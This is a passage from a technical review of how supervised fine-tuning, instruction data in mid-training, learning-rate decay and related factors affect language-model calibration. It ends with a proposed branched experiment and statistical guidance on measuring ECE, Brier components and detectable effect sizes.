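Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, provide the clearest before-and-after figures. They fine-tuned three base models on Tülu 3 and on OpenHermes, both instruction collections. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. The table shows the ECE across all languages.

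| Test | Model | Base | After SFT on OpenHermes | After SFT on Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU | Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| GlobalMMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| GlobalMMLU | Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| MMLU-ProX | Mistral 7B | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| MMLU-ProX | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| MMLU-ProX | Gemma 2 2B | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |

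On GlobalMMLU, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) tripled after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The same thing happened in languages missing from the SFT data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same. Each language had at least 12,000 questions, so chance cannot explain the larger differences.

SFT did not always make calibration worse. Mistral's ECE on MMLU-ProX fell slightly, though it started from a poor level.

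An earlier study by three of the same researchers tested the models in English. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned similar models on three datasets and looked for a way to prevent overconfidence. Their remedy, label smoothing, changes the target of training. Ordinary log loss gives the token that actually came next a weight of 1. Label smoothing gives it 1 − β and spreads the remaining β evenly over all K entries in the vocabulary. If a token's true probability is q, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is then

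p = (1 − β) · q + β / K

The table shows the ECE on MMLU after ordinary SFT and after SFT with β = 0.1. The prompts contained five solved examples.

| SFT dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

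These figures do not include the base models, so they are better evidence about which datasets do more harm than about how much harm SFT does. (The study also covers HellaSwag, but its six values for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca are identical, which is probably a copying error.)

Ordinary SFT may produce a level of confidence that suits the training conversations but is too high for exam questions. This would explain why label smoothing improved calibration on MMLU in all nine cases, even though it should make a model underconfident on its own training data. With β = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, the best prediction under smoothing for a token that follows 90 percent of the time is about 0.81.

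### Why do the results differ?

The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Mistral 7B, which Nakkiran and colleagues used, was the least affected model in the multilingual study. On GlobalMMLU, SFT raised its ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with about 0.05 for Llama and 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemma. A change as small as Mistral's would look like no change beside the much larger damage from DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues might have reached a different conclusion about SFT if they had used Gemma 2 2B.

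The studies also measured different properties. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled whole answers, while the two studies by Huang and colleagues compared the probabilities of given options. SFT might affect option probabilities more than the spread of sampled answers, but none of these studies measured both on the same SFT model.

The prompt format is an unlikely explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the Zephyr models with a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that using a chat template with fully post-trained models raised the average ECE by 2.7 percentage points. If SFT-only models react the same way, the template should have made Zephyr's calibration look worse.

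A more important difference is how closely the test resembles the training data. As the theory would suggest, two experiments that trained and tested models on the same kind of task had good results:

- *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* started from a model that gave almost every answer a confidence near 1. SFT on the correct decisions brought the ECE down to about 0.07 on commonsense questions and 0.04 on content moderation, while reinforcement learning barely improved it.
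- *Know When You're Wrong* describes training an already post-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on identical data in three ways. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, and reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) covers tasks with a single decision token, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) covers seven datasets. The second paper's DPO comparison is somewhat artificial because the rejected response was an empty string on two of the datasets. The SFT results still show that training with log loss on questions and answers does not inevitably cause overconfidence.

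Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the damage they observed to the distance between SFT data and exam questions. They cite a mathematical bound on the error a model makes on unfamiliar data, which contains the term

d / σ_min

Here d is the number of features the model uses to represent its input, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix. If some features become nearly redundant, σ_min approaches zero and the bound grows. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which would raise the bound. But a higher bound only allows for more miscalibration and does not show that it happens.

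The breadth of the data also seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues found that Alpaca's responses form tight clusters of similar meaning, while OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread, and they suspect that this is why Alpaca damaged calibration more. In the label-smoothing study, Mistral and Llama also had their highest ECE after ordinary SFT on Alpaca, while Gemma was about equally overconfident after all three datasets. OpenHermes is also synthetic, but Mistral and Llama had their lowest ECE with it, so synthetic origin alone does not explain Alpaca's effect.

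The number of passes can determine whether SFT improves or worsens calibration, as the OpenAssistant run on MMLU showed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that how well a model's confidence ranks good answers above bad ones, a separate property from calibration, also changes greatly between passes. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the ranking score for average token probability rose from 0.06 to 0.36 after one pass, then fell slightly to 0.35 by the end of training. SFT can therefore make confidence more useful for ranking answers even if calibration worsens.

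It is unclear how the learning rate affects calibration. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0003 for LoRA, so their comparison changed both the method and the rate. LoRA did less harm at the higher rate, but the two rates are not equivalent because LoRA changes far fewer weights. In both of their studies, Huang and colleagues tried four rates for each model and kept the best, but they did not compare calibration across the rates. A rate chosen for accuracy might not be the best for calibration.

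### How narrow data reduces variety

Training on a narrow set of answers can also make a model's own answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning.

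The Think-SFT checkpoint was trained on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning from two teacher models, and its responses were 62 percent less diverse than the base model's. Responses from the Instruct-SFT checkpoint, which was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, were 38 percent less diverse than the base model's.

Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, not from the base model, so the two figures do not cleanly compare narrow and broad data. The broader data restored some of the diversity that the narrower data had removed. The experiment does not show how much diversity the broader data would have removed if the developers had trained the base model on it directly.

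A model can also lose diversity without becoming worse calibrated. Correct answers to the same problem resemble one another, so a more accurate model should give less varied responses. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56 percent of the problems on a single attempt and Think-SFT solved 92 percent. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct solutions accounted for less than 10 percent of the lost diversity on one programming test, but 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

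A model can become overconfident if its responses converge faster than its accuracy improves. For example, if agreement among its samples rises from 60 to 90 percent but its most common answer is still right only 60 percent of the time, its semantic confidence is too high by 30 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues did not test for this. They also sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes responses more alike than sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities would.

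### From SFT to mid-training

The studies of SFT show that training with log loss does not guarantee calibration on every test. Repetition and narrow data probably increase the risk of miscalibration. Both lessons should apply to mid-training, but the effect may differ in size.

Instruction data makes up all of an SFT dataset but only a minority of the mid-training mixtures for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Training on the rest of each mixture still penalises poor predictions on other kinds of text. If SFT damages calibration partly by making the model forget what it learned in pretraining, as the LoRA results suggest, including this other text should reduce the damage.

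Mid-training also repeats instruction data less. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used less than a third of their pool of multiple-choice questions, so they had no need to repeat any. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, most of the harm to calibration came during later passes over the data, and a first pass sometimes improved calibration on MMLU.

Training on those multiple-choice questions could even improve answer-letter calibration. Exam questions are an unfamiliar task for a model fine-tuned on conversations, but Olmo 3 was trained on millions of them during mid-training. SFT on the tested task gave good results, which suggests that such training helps if the answers are reliable and the model does not memorise them.

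The total amount of instruction data is a reason for caution. Three passes over the OpenAssistant examples would have come to less than 70 million tokens, even if every example had filled the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contained about 28 billion tokens of instruction data, roughly 400 times as many, although dilution and variety may make each token less harmful.

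The base models in the newer studies may also have seen instruction data before SFT. If so, the multilingual study measured the effect of adding more instruction data, which could be smaller or larger than the effect of the first exposure. LLaMA-7B, released in early 2023, was probably closer to a model trained without such data, but it is much weaker than current models.

Finally, mid-training usually applies the loss to the user's request as well as the response, so the model also keeps learning how people write questions. None of these experiments tested whether this protects calibration. A mid-training recipe that applied the loss only to responses and repeated a narrow dataset from one or two teacher models would resemble SFT much more closely, and its developers would have more reason to expect overconfidence.

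## What else could change a base model's calibration?

Developers usually add instruction data in mid-training, when they also lower the learning rate, change the rest of the mixture, and sometimes average checkpoints or extend the context. Any of these changes could also affect measured calibration. Learning-rate decay and practice on exam formats probably improve it, so they could hide harm from instruction data. Repeated text and synthetic text with little variety tend to make a model overconfident, which a researcher could wrongly blame on instruction data.

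### Learning-rate decay

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. In OLMo 2's mid-training, Walsh and colleagues lowered it linearly to zero while switching from the web-heavy data mixture to the selected one. Comparing the checkpoints before and after that stage therefore shows the combined effect of both changes.

The effects of better data and a falling learning rate are easy to confuse. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop in loss at the end of training to better data, but the developers were lowering the learning rate to zero over the same steps, which may well account for part of the drop. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), models whose learning rate fell to zero had consistently lower loss than models whose rate stopped at a higher value.

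Learning rate decay probably also improves calibration, because large steps make a model's probabilities fluctuate. Each batch of text contains only a sample of the ways a phrase can continue, and a large step moves the prediction too far towards that sample. Suppose two tokens each follow a phrase half the time. The model might give them 0.6 and 0.4 at one moment, and 0.4 and 0.6 at another. Its top guess would have a confidence of 0.6 but be right only half the time, so the model would be overconfident by 0.1. With smaller steps, both probabilities would settle near 0.5.

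Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They compare the loss to a valley with a river along its floor. Large steps carry the model quickly down the river but also bounce it between the hillsides. In a simplified setting where the river is straight, they prove that the bouncing adds about

(d − 1) · η · σ² / 2

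to the loss. Here d is the number of parameters, η is the learning rate, and σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction. The extra loss is proportional to η, so it disappears as the learning rate falls to zero.

Wen and colleagues attribute the hillsides to ambiguous text. In a toy language, a model has to predict a resident's name from their city. The loss is most sharply curved for cities with varied names. Its sharpness is 1 − Σ P², where P is the share of residents with each name, so it is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.5 if residents are split evenly between two names. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences of this kind, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The falling rate helped more where names were more varied (correlation 0.39), and did slightly worse than the constant rate on cities where nearly everyone shared a name.

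This evidence about calibration is indirect because it comes from log loss. If the result holds in real pretraining, decay should reduce overconfidence on ambiguous text and could offset some of the harm from instruction data introduced at the same time.

The OLMo 2 experiments show that learning-rate decay can raise some benchmark scores without new kinds of data. In one run, Walsh and colleagues lowered the learning rate over 50 billion tokens of the ordinary pretraining mixture. The average score on multiple-choice tasks rose from 69.6 to 74.0, and MMLU rose from 59.8 to 61.8. With a mixture that included mathematics and instruction data, the scores reached 75.7 and 63.1, so more than half of the gain on both measures did not require those data. GSM8K fell slightly on the ordinary mixture, from 28.5 to 27.0. Walsh and colleagues did not report calibration for any of these runs.

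### Length of training

A finished base model has also trained for longer than an earlier checkpoint, and studies disagree about what that does.

Zhu and colleagues tracked Pythia-1.4B's calibration on MMLU and ordinary text during pretraining. The model's accuracy on MMLU barely rose above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but its calibration error kept falling, probably because its confidence was dropping towards 25 percent. The MMLU error rose again at the last checkpoint, step 143,000, which they tentatively interpret as overfitting. One checkpoint of one model is weak evidence of overfitting, particularly since the error on ordinary text stayed low.

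We also cannot use the Pythia checkpoints to separate the effect of longer training from that of learning-rate decay. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that the intermediate checkpoints never went through a decay of their own.

Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, found that calibration got worse during training without any instruction data. Durai trained GPT-2 five times for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Between the first and second halves of training, the ECE on Wikipedia text rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 while the model became more confident. On news articles from another corpus, it rose from about 0.033 to 0.040. The pattern appeared in all five runs. (Durai gives the first increase as 23.4 percent, but the rounded figures imply about 18 percent.)

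On Wikipedia text, the increase was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The runs also look more like fine-tuning than pretraining. The entropy of the predictions averaged 1.35 nats over the first half of training, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. An untrained GPT-2 starts near 10.8 nats, so Durai probably began with pretrained weights. WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so the training probably covered it several times. That repetition could explain the growing overconfidence.

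Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a cleaner test of training length on small models that read text one byte at a time, giving each training length its own learning-rate decay. To estimate miscalibration, they fitted a small network to correct a model's predictions on half of the held-out text, then measured how much the correction lowered the log loss on the other half. The correction would not lower the loss of a perfectly calibrated model.

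Training on eight times as much text had no consistent effect on this gain. It fell from 8.7 to 7.2 thousandths of a bit per byte for the smallest model and from 0.38 to 0.05 for the largest, which had 170 million parameters. But for the second largest it rose from 0.18 to 0.38. All these gains are tiny compared with the loss a better model could still remove.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested image classifiers, varying the number of pretraining images and the number of training steps separately. More images made no significant difference to calibration, while more steps improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Unlike base models, these classifiers were fine-tuned before the test.

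Longer training therefore does not consistently improve or worsen calibration. The byte-level results suggest that it has only a small effect on next-token calibration in a language model that sees most of its text once.

### Practice on exam tasks

Newer base models have been trained more on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from leaking the test questions themselves. Training on the test task includes adding instruction data to pretraining, but also choosing a web mixture because it raises benchmark scores.

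Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

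Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the lead by training older models on the practice material for one pass. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without that training. The lead also depended on the format of the questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities of written-out answers, but they had a large lead when the same questions came with lettered options.

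These experiments measured only accuracy, but a change in accuracy can change the ECE even if confidence stays the same. Suppose two models each give the same confidence to every answer, and practice raises the accuracy of both by 7 points without changing their confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.10 → 0.03 |
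| B | 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.07 |

Model A now looks much better calibrated and model B much worse. A 7-point gain on MMLU, like the one in the Index-1.9B ablation, could therefore change the ECE by as much as 0.07, more than the entire ECE of most base models in recent tests.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found a real case that resembles model A. Shen asked eleven assistants to state their confidence as a number, and the median was between 80 and 100 percent for every model on both tests. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 34 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.50. The largest model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, answered 92 percent correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The larger models' stated confidence was no lower than the smaller ones', but their accuracy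 was higher and so closer to it. Most studies of base models use token probabilities instead of stated confidence, but the arithmetic is the same.

Exam questions in the training data would probably change a model's confidence as well. Training with log loss on questions the model hasn't seen before pushes its confidence towards its accuracy, so its answer-letter calibration would most likely improve. That could hide harm elsewhere, because the model's ECE on MMLU might fall while its predictions on web text or its free-form answers became less well calibrated.

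Exam practice overlaps with instruction data as an explanation, because instruction data is one source of that practice. But a web mixture chosen for its benchmark scores could produce some of the same gain without any added instruction data.

### Repeated, synthetic and web-borne text

Training a model repeatedly on the same text, or on text that another model wrote, can make it overconfident whether or not the text is formatted as instructions. In the self-training experiment by Sumit and colleagues, repetition caused most of the loss of entropy. The number of training steps does not fully explain this. In a control run, the model trained twice on a random half of its answers, which took as many steps as training once on all of them, but it kept 88 percent of its entropy each round instead of 94 percent.

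The standard procedure, which trained on every answer twice, also lowered accuracy from 87 to 80 percent on the 20 percent of exam questions where the model was most confident. The researchers then tried training only on the half of the answers in which the model was most confident, a filter that others had proposed for synthetic data. This increased overconfidence in the one run they did.

A developer can also train a small student model to match a larger teacher model's full next-token probabilities, a form of distillation. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so in principle the student inherits the teacher's calibration. If the teacher were an assistant that gave its answers a probability of 0.9 but was right 60 percent of the time, the student would learn the same overconfidence, even if the training text contained no instructions.

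Less varied data might improve entropy calibration. Cao and colleagues found that entropy calibration hardly improved with model size in Pythia and Llama 2 on Wikipedia text and stories. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the calibration error fell by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in size. They suspect the difference comes from mid-training on better and less diverse data, which could limit the entropy that otherwise builds up in long generated texts. They could not test this because only Pythia's training details are public.

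Chatbot text also gets into pretraining data by accident. People post their conversations with chatbots, and websites publish articles that chatbots wrote, so a recent web crawl contains both even if the developer adds no instruction data. A checkpoint trained without added instruction data would then be more like one trained with it, and comparing the two would understate the effect of instruction data.

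So far, such text seems to have done little harm to next-token calibration on web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested base models on 96 texts from an August 2026 web crawl and compared each model's top guess with the actual token at about 90,000 positions.

| Family | Number of models | ECE in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

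Pythia's training corpus dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. The Qwen models are much newer, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Qwen's developers already included instruction data in pretraining in 2023. Yet the Qwen models were about as well calibrated as Pythia. Fitting a temperature lowered their log loss by less than 0.02 percent, so there was almost no general overconfidence to correct.

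This is the best available evidence on next-token calibration in recent base models, but the model families differ in many ways besides their exposure to chat and instruction data. The test also averages over all positions in ordinary web texts, so it would not reveal a distortion confined to the text that follows a bare question, where theory predicts the largest distortion.

### Averaged checkpoints and longer contexts

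Walsh and colleagues ran OLMo 2's mid-training several times with the data in different orders, then averaged the weights of the resulting models. They used three runs for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for each of the larger ones.

Averaging several models could produce a less confident one. The argument is clearest when their probabilities are averaged, rather than their weights. A calibrated model's average entropy equals its log loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that averaging the probabilities of models that disagree lowers the log loss and raises the entropy. If every model was calibrated, the average therefore has more entropy than log loss, so it is underconfident.

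If models have similar weights, averaging those weights should resemble averaging the models' logits. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the logits of their byte-level models, calibration hardly changed. In one setting with the smallest models, for example, a fitted correction reduced loss by 0.0090 bits per byte for the combined predictions and 0.0087 for single models. The researchers also found that models disagree less when they share more of their training. The three runs of OLMo 2 7B shared 3.9 trillion tokens of training and then trained separately for only 50 billion each, so averaging their weights probably had little effect on calibration.

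The effect of context extension is harder to predict. Developers train the model further on long documents and often change how it represents the position of each token. Both changes could affect the model's predictions, but nobody appears to have published measurements of a base model's calibration before and after this stage. Developers can also add more instruction data during this stage, as they did for Trinity Large.

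### The prompt

A checkpoint's measured calibration also depends on the prompt. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the ECE of post-trained models was on average 2.7 percentage points higher with the chat template than with a plain prompt, and the increase ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 4.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The template may not account for the whole increase, because the wording also changed slightly. The plain prompt introduced a multiple-choice question "with answer", while the chat prompt included an instruction to answer it.

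The speaker's role can affect calibration more than the template does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the user's turn or the assistant's, and measured P(True). On average, the models' confidence was 16 percentage points higher and their ECE 10 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test base models with the chat template, and the direction of the effect there probably depends on the training data. If a model was never trained on a chat template, the special tokens are unfamiliar, and it may give much of its probability to tokens other than the answer letters. A model trained on chats in that template might look better calibrated because it has learned the format, or worse because the template makes it predict the kind of confident answer common in its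 chat data.

A prompt can also change whether a model reasons before it answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues predict that such reasoning can break a base model's calibration. If instruction data taught a model to reason without being asked, its calibration error could rise even if the prompt stayed the same.

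## How could an effect of instruction data be isolated?

A researcher could isolate the effect by taking one checkpoint from before learning-rate decay and training several copies of it to the end, changing only the data or the learning rate. Comparing the calibration of the finished copies would separate the effect of the instruction data from the effects of the decay and of the facts the data contains. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but several groups have run most of its parts for other purposes.

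### Existing experiments to build on

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, used a similar design. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each, mostly from the C4 web corpus. Partway through, they replaced some of the web text with one of five alternatives: code (20 percent), mathematics (12 percent), FLAN instruction data (5 percent), general knowledge and dialogue (20 percent) or better web pages (20 percent). A control run continued on C4 alone, with every other setting the same. They introduced FLAN about two thirds of the way through, so those models trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of it.

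They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets, with five random seeds for each, and measured log loss. In the largest model, FLAN changed the loss on the fine-tuning tasks by at most 0.002 and the loss on C4 by at most 0.009. The code mixture, by comparison, lowered the loss on Python code by 0.286.

Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration, which could change noticeably even when log loss changes little. They also seem to have varied the random seed only for fine-tuning. FLAN raised the loss on Python code by 0.146 in the smallest model but by only 0.004 in the next size up, and without repeated mid-training runs it is hard to say whether the larger increase is more than chance.

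Timing also mattered in the two smallest models, where a mixture with 80 percent code worked best when it started early but did worse than one with 10 percent code when it started late. An experiment that adds instruction data in the decay phase may therefore be weak evidence about a model that saw such data from the beginning.

The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B is a practical starting point. Banaei and colleagues re-ran its mid-training from the released checkpoint, including its optimizer state, and kept the data in its original order. They replaced only 0.2 percent of the text chunks, so the institute's own run, which used otherwise identical text, served as a control.

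Experiments on larger models are also feasible. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters further mid-training on about 27 billion tokens. Their data included chats with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, but the mixtures they compared differed in mathematics, code and science. They also started with finished base models, which may already have been trained on instruction data.

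### The branches

Six branches would cover the main explanations.

| Branch | Learning rate | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Stays at its starting value | Ordinary text |
| Plain | Falls to zero | Ordinary text |
| Instructions, three versions | Falls to zero | Ordinary text, with instruction data in place of 1, 7 or 20 percent of the tokens |
| Prose control | Falls to zero | Ordinary text plus the facts and answers from the 7 percent version, rewritten as plain prose |

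All the branches train on the same number of tokens. The difference between the constant and plain branches measures the effect of learning-rate decay. The difference between the plain branch and an instruction branch measures the total effect of the instruction data, including anything the model learns from its content. Comparing the 7 percent version with the prose control separates the effect of the data's form from the effect of its content.

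In the prose control, a question about the boiling point of ethanol and its answer would become the sentence "Ethanol boils at 78 degrees Celsius." The same language model should write both versions. Otherwise the two branches would also differ in the style and variety of their synthetic text. Prose usually takes fewer tokens than a question and answer, so the researcher should include the same number of facts in both branches and fill the remaining space in the prose branch with ordinary text.

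This control works well for factual questions but less well for other requests. A request for a poem contains no fact to restate, so the best available control is probably the poem without the request. Multiple-choice questions are also difficult to control for, because rewriting them removes the wrong options. A seventh branch with no multiple-choice questions would show how much of the effect comes from practice with such questions.

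Comparing the three shares of instruction data tests whether the effect grows with the share. Using the numbers from the earlier theoretical example, if the finished model reflected only its last training mixture, the optimal probability that a bare question came from a chat would be 0.17 at a share of 1 percent, 0.60 at 7 percent and 0.83 at 20 percent. Most of the shift would then occur below 7 percent, so a study that compared only 7 and 20 percent could easily miss the effect.

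OLMo 2's mid-training mixture contains FLAN, Stack Exchange and many worked mathematics problems, which the researcher would have to remove from the branch trained on ordinary text. The added text should also cover the same subjects in both branches. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers, the model's log loss on similar papers it had never seen fell by 0.042 per token. Training on a paper itself lowered the loss on that paper by only a further 0.023. Instruction data about medicine could similarly change predictions on medical questions that it does not contain.

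### Why each branch needs several runs

Two training runs on the same text in different orders end with slightly different weights. Suppose that, for this reason alone, average confidence minus accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run per branch, the difference between two branches would have a standard error of 0.014, so a measured shift of 0.02 would be weak evidence of an effect, however many questions the test contained. With four runs per branch, the standard error would fall to 0.007. Using the same four data orders in every branch should cancel some of the remaining noise.

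Four runs of six branches, at 50 billion tokens per branch, total 1.2 trillion tokens, about 30 percent of the number used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B.

The figure of 0.01 is a guess, but a researcher could replace it with a measurement. The Allen Institute released three mid-training runs of OLMo 2 1B that differ only in their random seed. Banaei and colleagues compared two of them on text that neither had seen, and found almost no average difference in log loss, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token across documents. Calibration might vary more than log loss does, or less. Measuring it in all three runs would require no new training.

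### What to test

The first test is next-token calibration on held-out web text. The researcher should report calibration separately for positions just after a bare question, since theory predicts the largest distortion there.

The plain branch will probably do worst on held-out chats, since it has hardly seen such text. The instruction branches should be well calibrated on them if training went as intended. Comparing held-out chats with chats from the training data would also reveal any memorisation.

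The evaluation should present multiple-choice questions with and without a chat template, and with and without solved examples. For a base model not trained on the template, it should separately report the total probability the model assigns to the four option letters. If that total is small, the probabilities rescaled over the four letters describe only a small part of the model's prediction.

OLMo 2 1B scored barely above guessing on MMLU before mid-training, so a plain branch at that size might never learn to use the answer letters. A model of about 7 billion parameters would suit the multiple-choice tests better.

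The last test measures semantic calibration by sampling free-form answers. The questions should concern facts absent from the added data, so that a branch can't do well just because it has read the answers. Banaei and colleagues looked for word-for-word overlaps of at least 40 words, which would miss a reworded fact. Searching for documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer would be safer. The researcher should also count how often each branch reasons before answering and keep those responses in the results, because unrequested reasoning is one way instruction data might harm calibration.

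Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question. Drawing more would help little, because beyond that number nearly all the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Only the second shrinks with more samples per question. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second sample per question removes a third of the variance, and further samples can never bring the total reduction above two thirds.

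Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. The warning applies even more to calibration, because temperature changes the confidence under study.

### Measures to report alongside ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show the direction of an error, whether a simple correction would remove it, or how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score covers the last point once it is split into three parts, as Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out:

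Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (confₖ − accₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (accₖ − acc)²

uncertainty = acc · (1 − acc)

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, confₖ and accₖ are their average confidence and accuracy, and acc is the accuracy over all n predictions. Reliability resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. Lower reliability is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between bins, which means the model's confidence helps identify its errors. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

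The ten guesses used earlier to illustrate ECE have a reliability of 0.0215, a resolution of 0.015 and an uncertainty of 0.24. These combine to 0.2465, but the actual Brier score is 0.2195. The two differ because the three parts ignore variation within bins, and in two of the bins the more confident guesses were more often right. Narrower bins reduce this discrepancy but make each bin noisier.

Log loss, which suits tests on web text, can be split in the same way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves this for every strictly proper scoring rule, which is one that gives its best expected score only to the true probabilities.

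The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one, while ECE can be the same for both. But opposite errors cancel in the signed gap, as they did when all ten guesses shared one bin.

Fitting a temperature helps to distinguish uniform sharpening from lost information, as in the tests of RLHF models. The researcher should fit the temperature on half of the questions and recompute the ECE on the other half.

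### How many questions are enough?

The signed gap has a simple standard error. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, starts from the identity

Brier = Var(confidence − outcome) + gap²

and the standard error over n questions is therefore √((Brier − gap²) / n). A perfectly calibrated model cannot have a Brier score above 0.25. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so the standard error for such a model is at most √(0.25 / 14,042), or about 0.004. It would be a little higher for a badly overconfident model.

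The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.006 if their errors are independent, so a shift of 0.02 is more than three standard errors. By Miller's formula, the smallest effect that a test would detect 80 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent significance level is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.017 here. With 285 questions, the number that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to have used, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.12, which is larger than any plausible effect of instruction data on most current base models.

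Both checkpoints answer the same questions, and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired analysis uses this by working with the difference on each question:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' errors (confidence minus outcome) on the same question. If r is 0.5, the smallest detectable shift falls to 0.012.

These figures are calculated as if the questions were independent. Miller found that grouping related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, but only a tenth larger on another test. Researchers who want to generalise beyond the subjects in MMLU should likewise group its questions by subject.

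Six branches also allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If the branches did not differ and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be 54 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing three or four contrasts in advance keeps that correction small.

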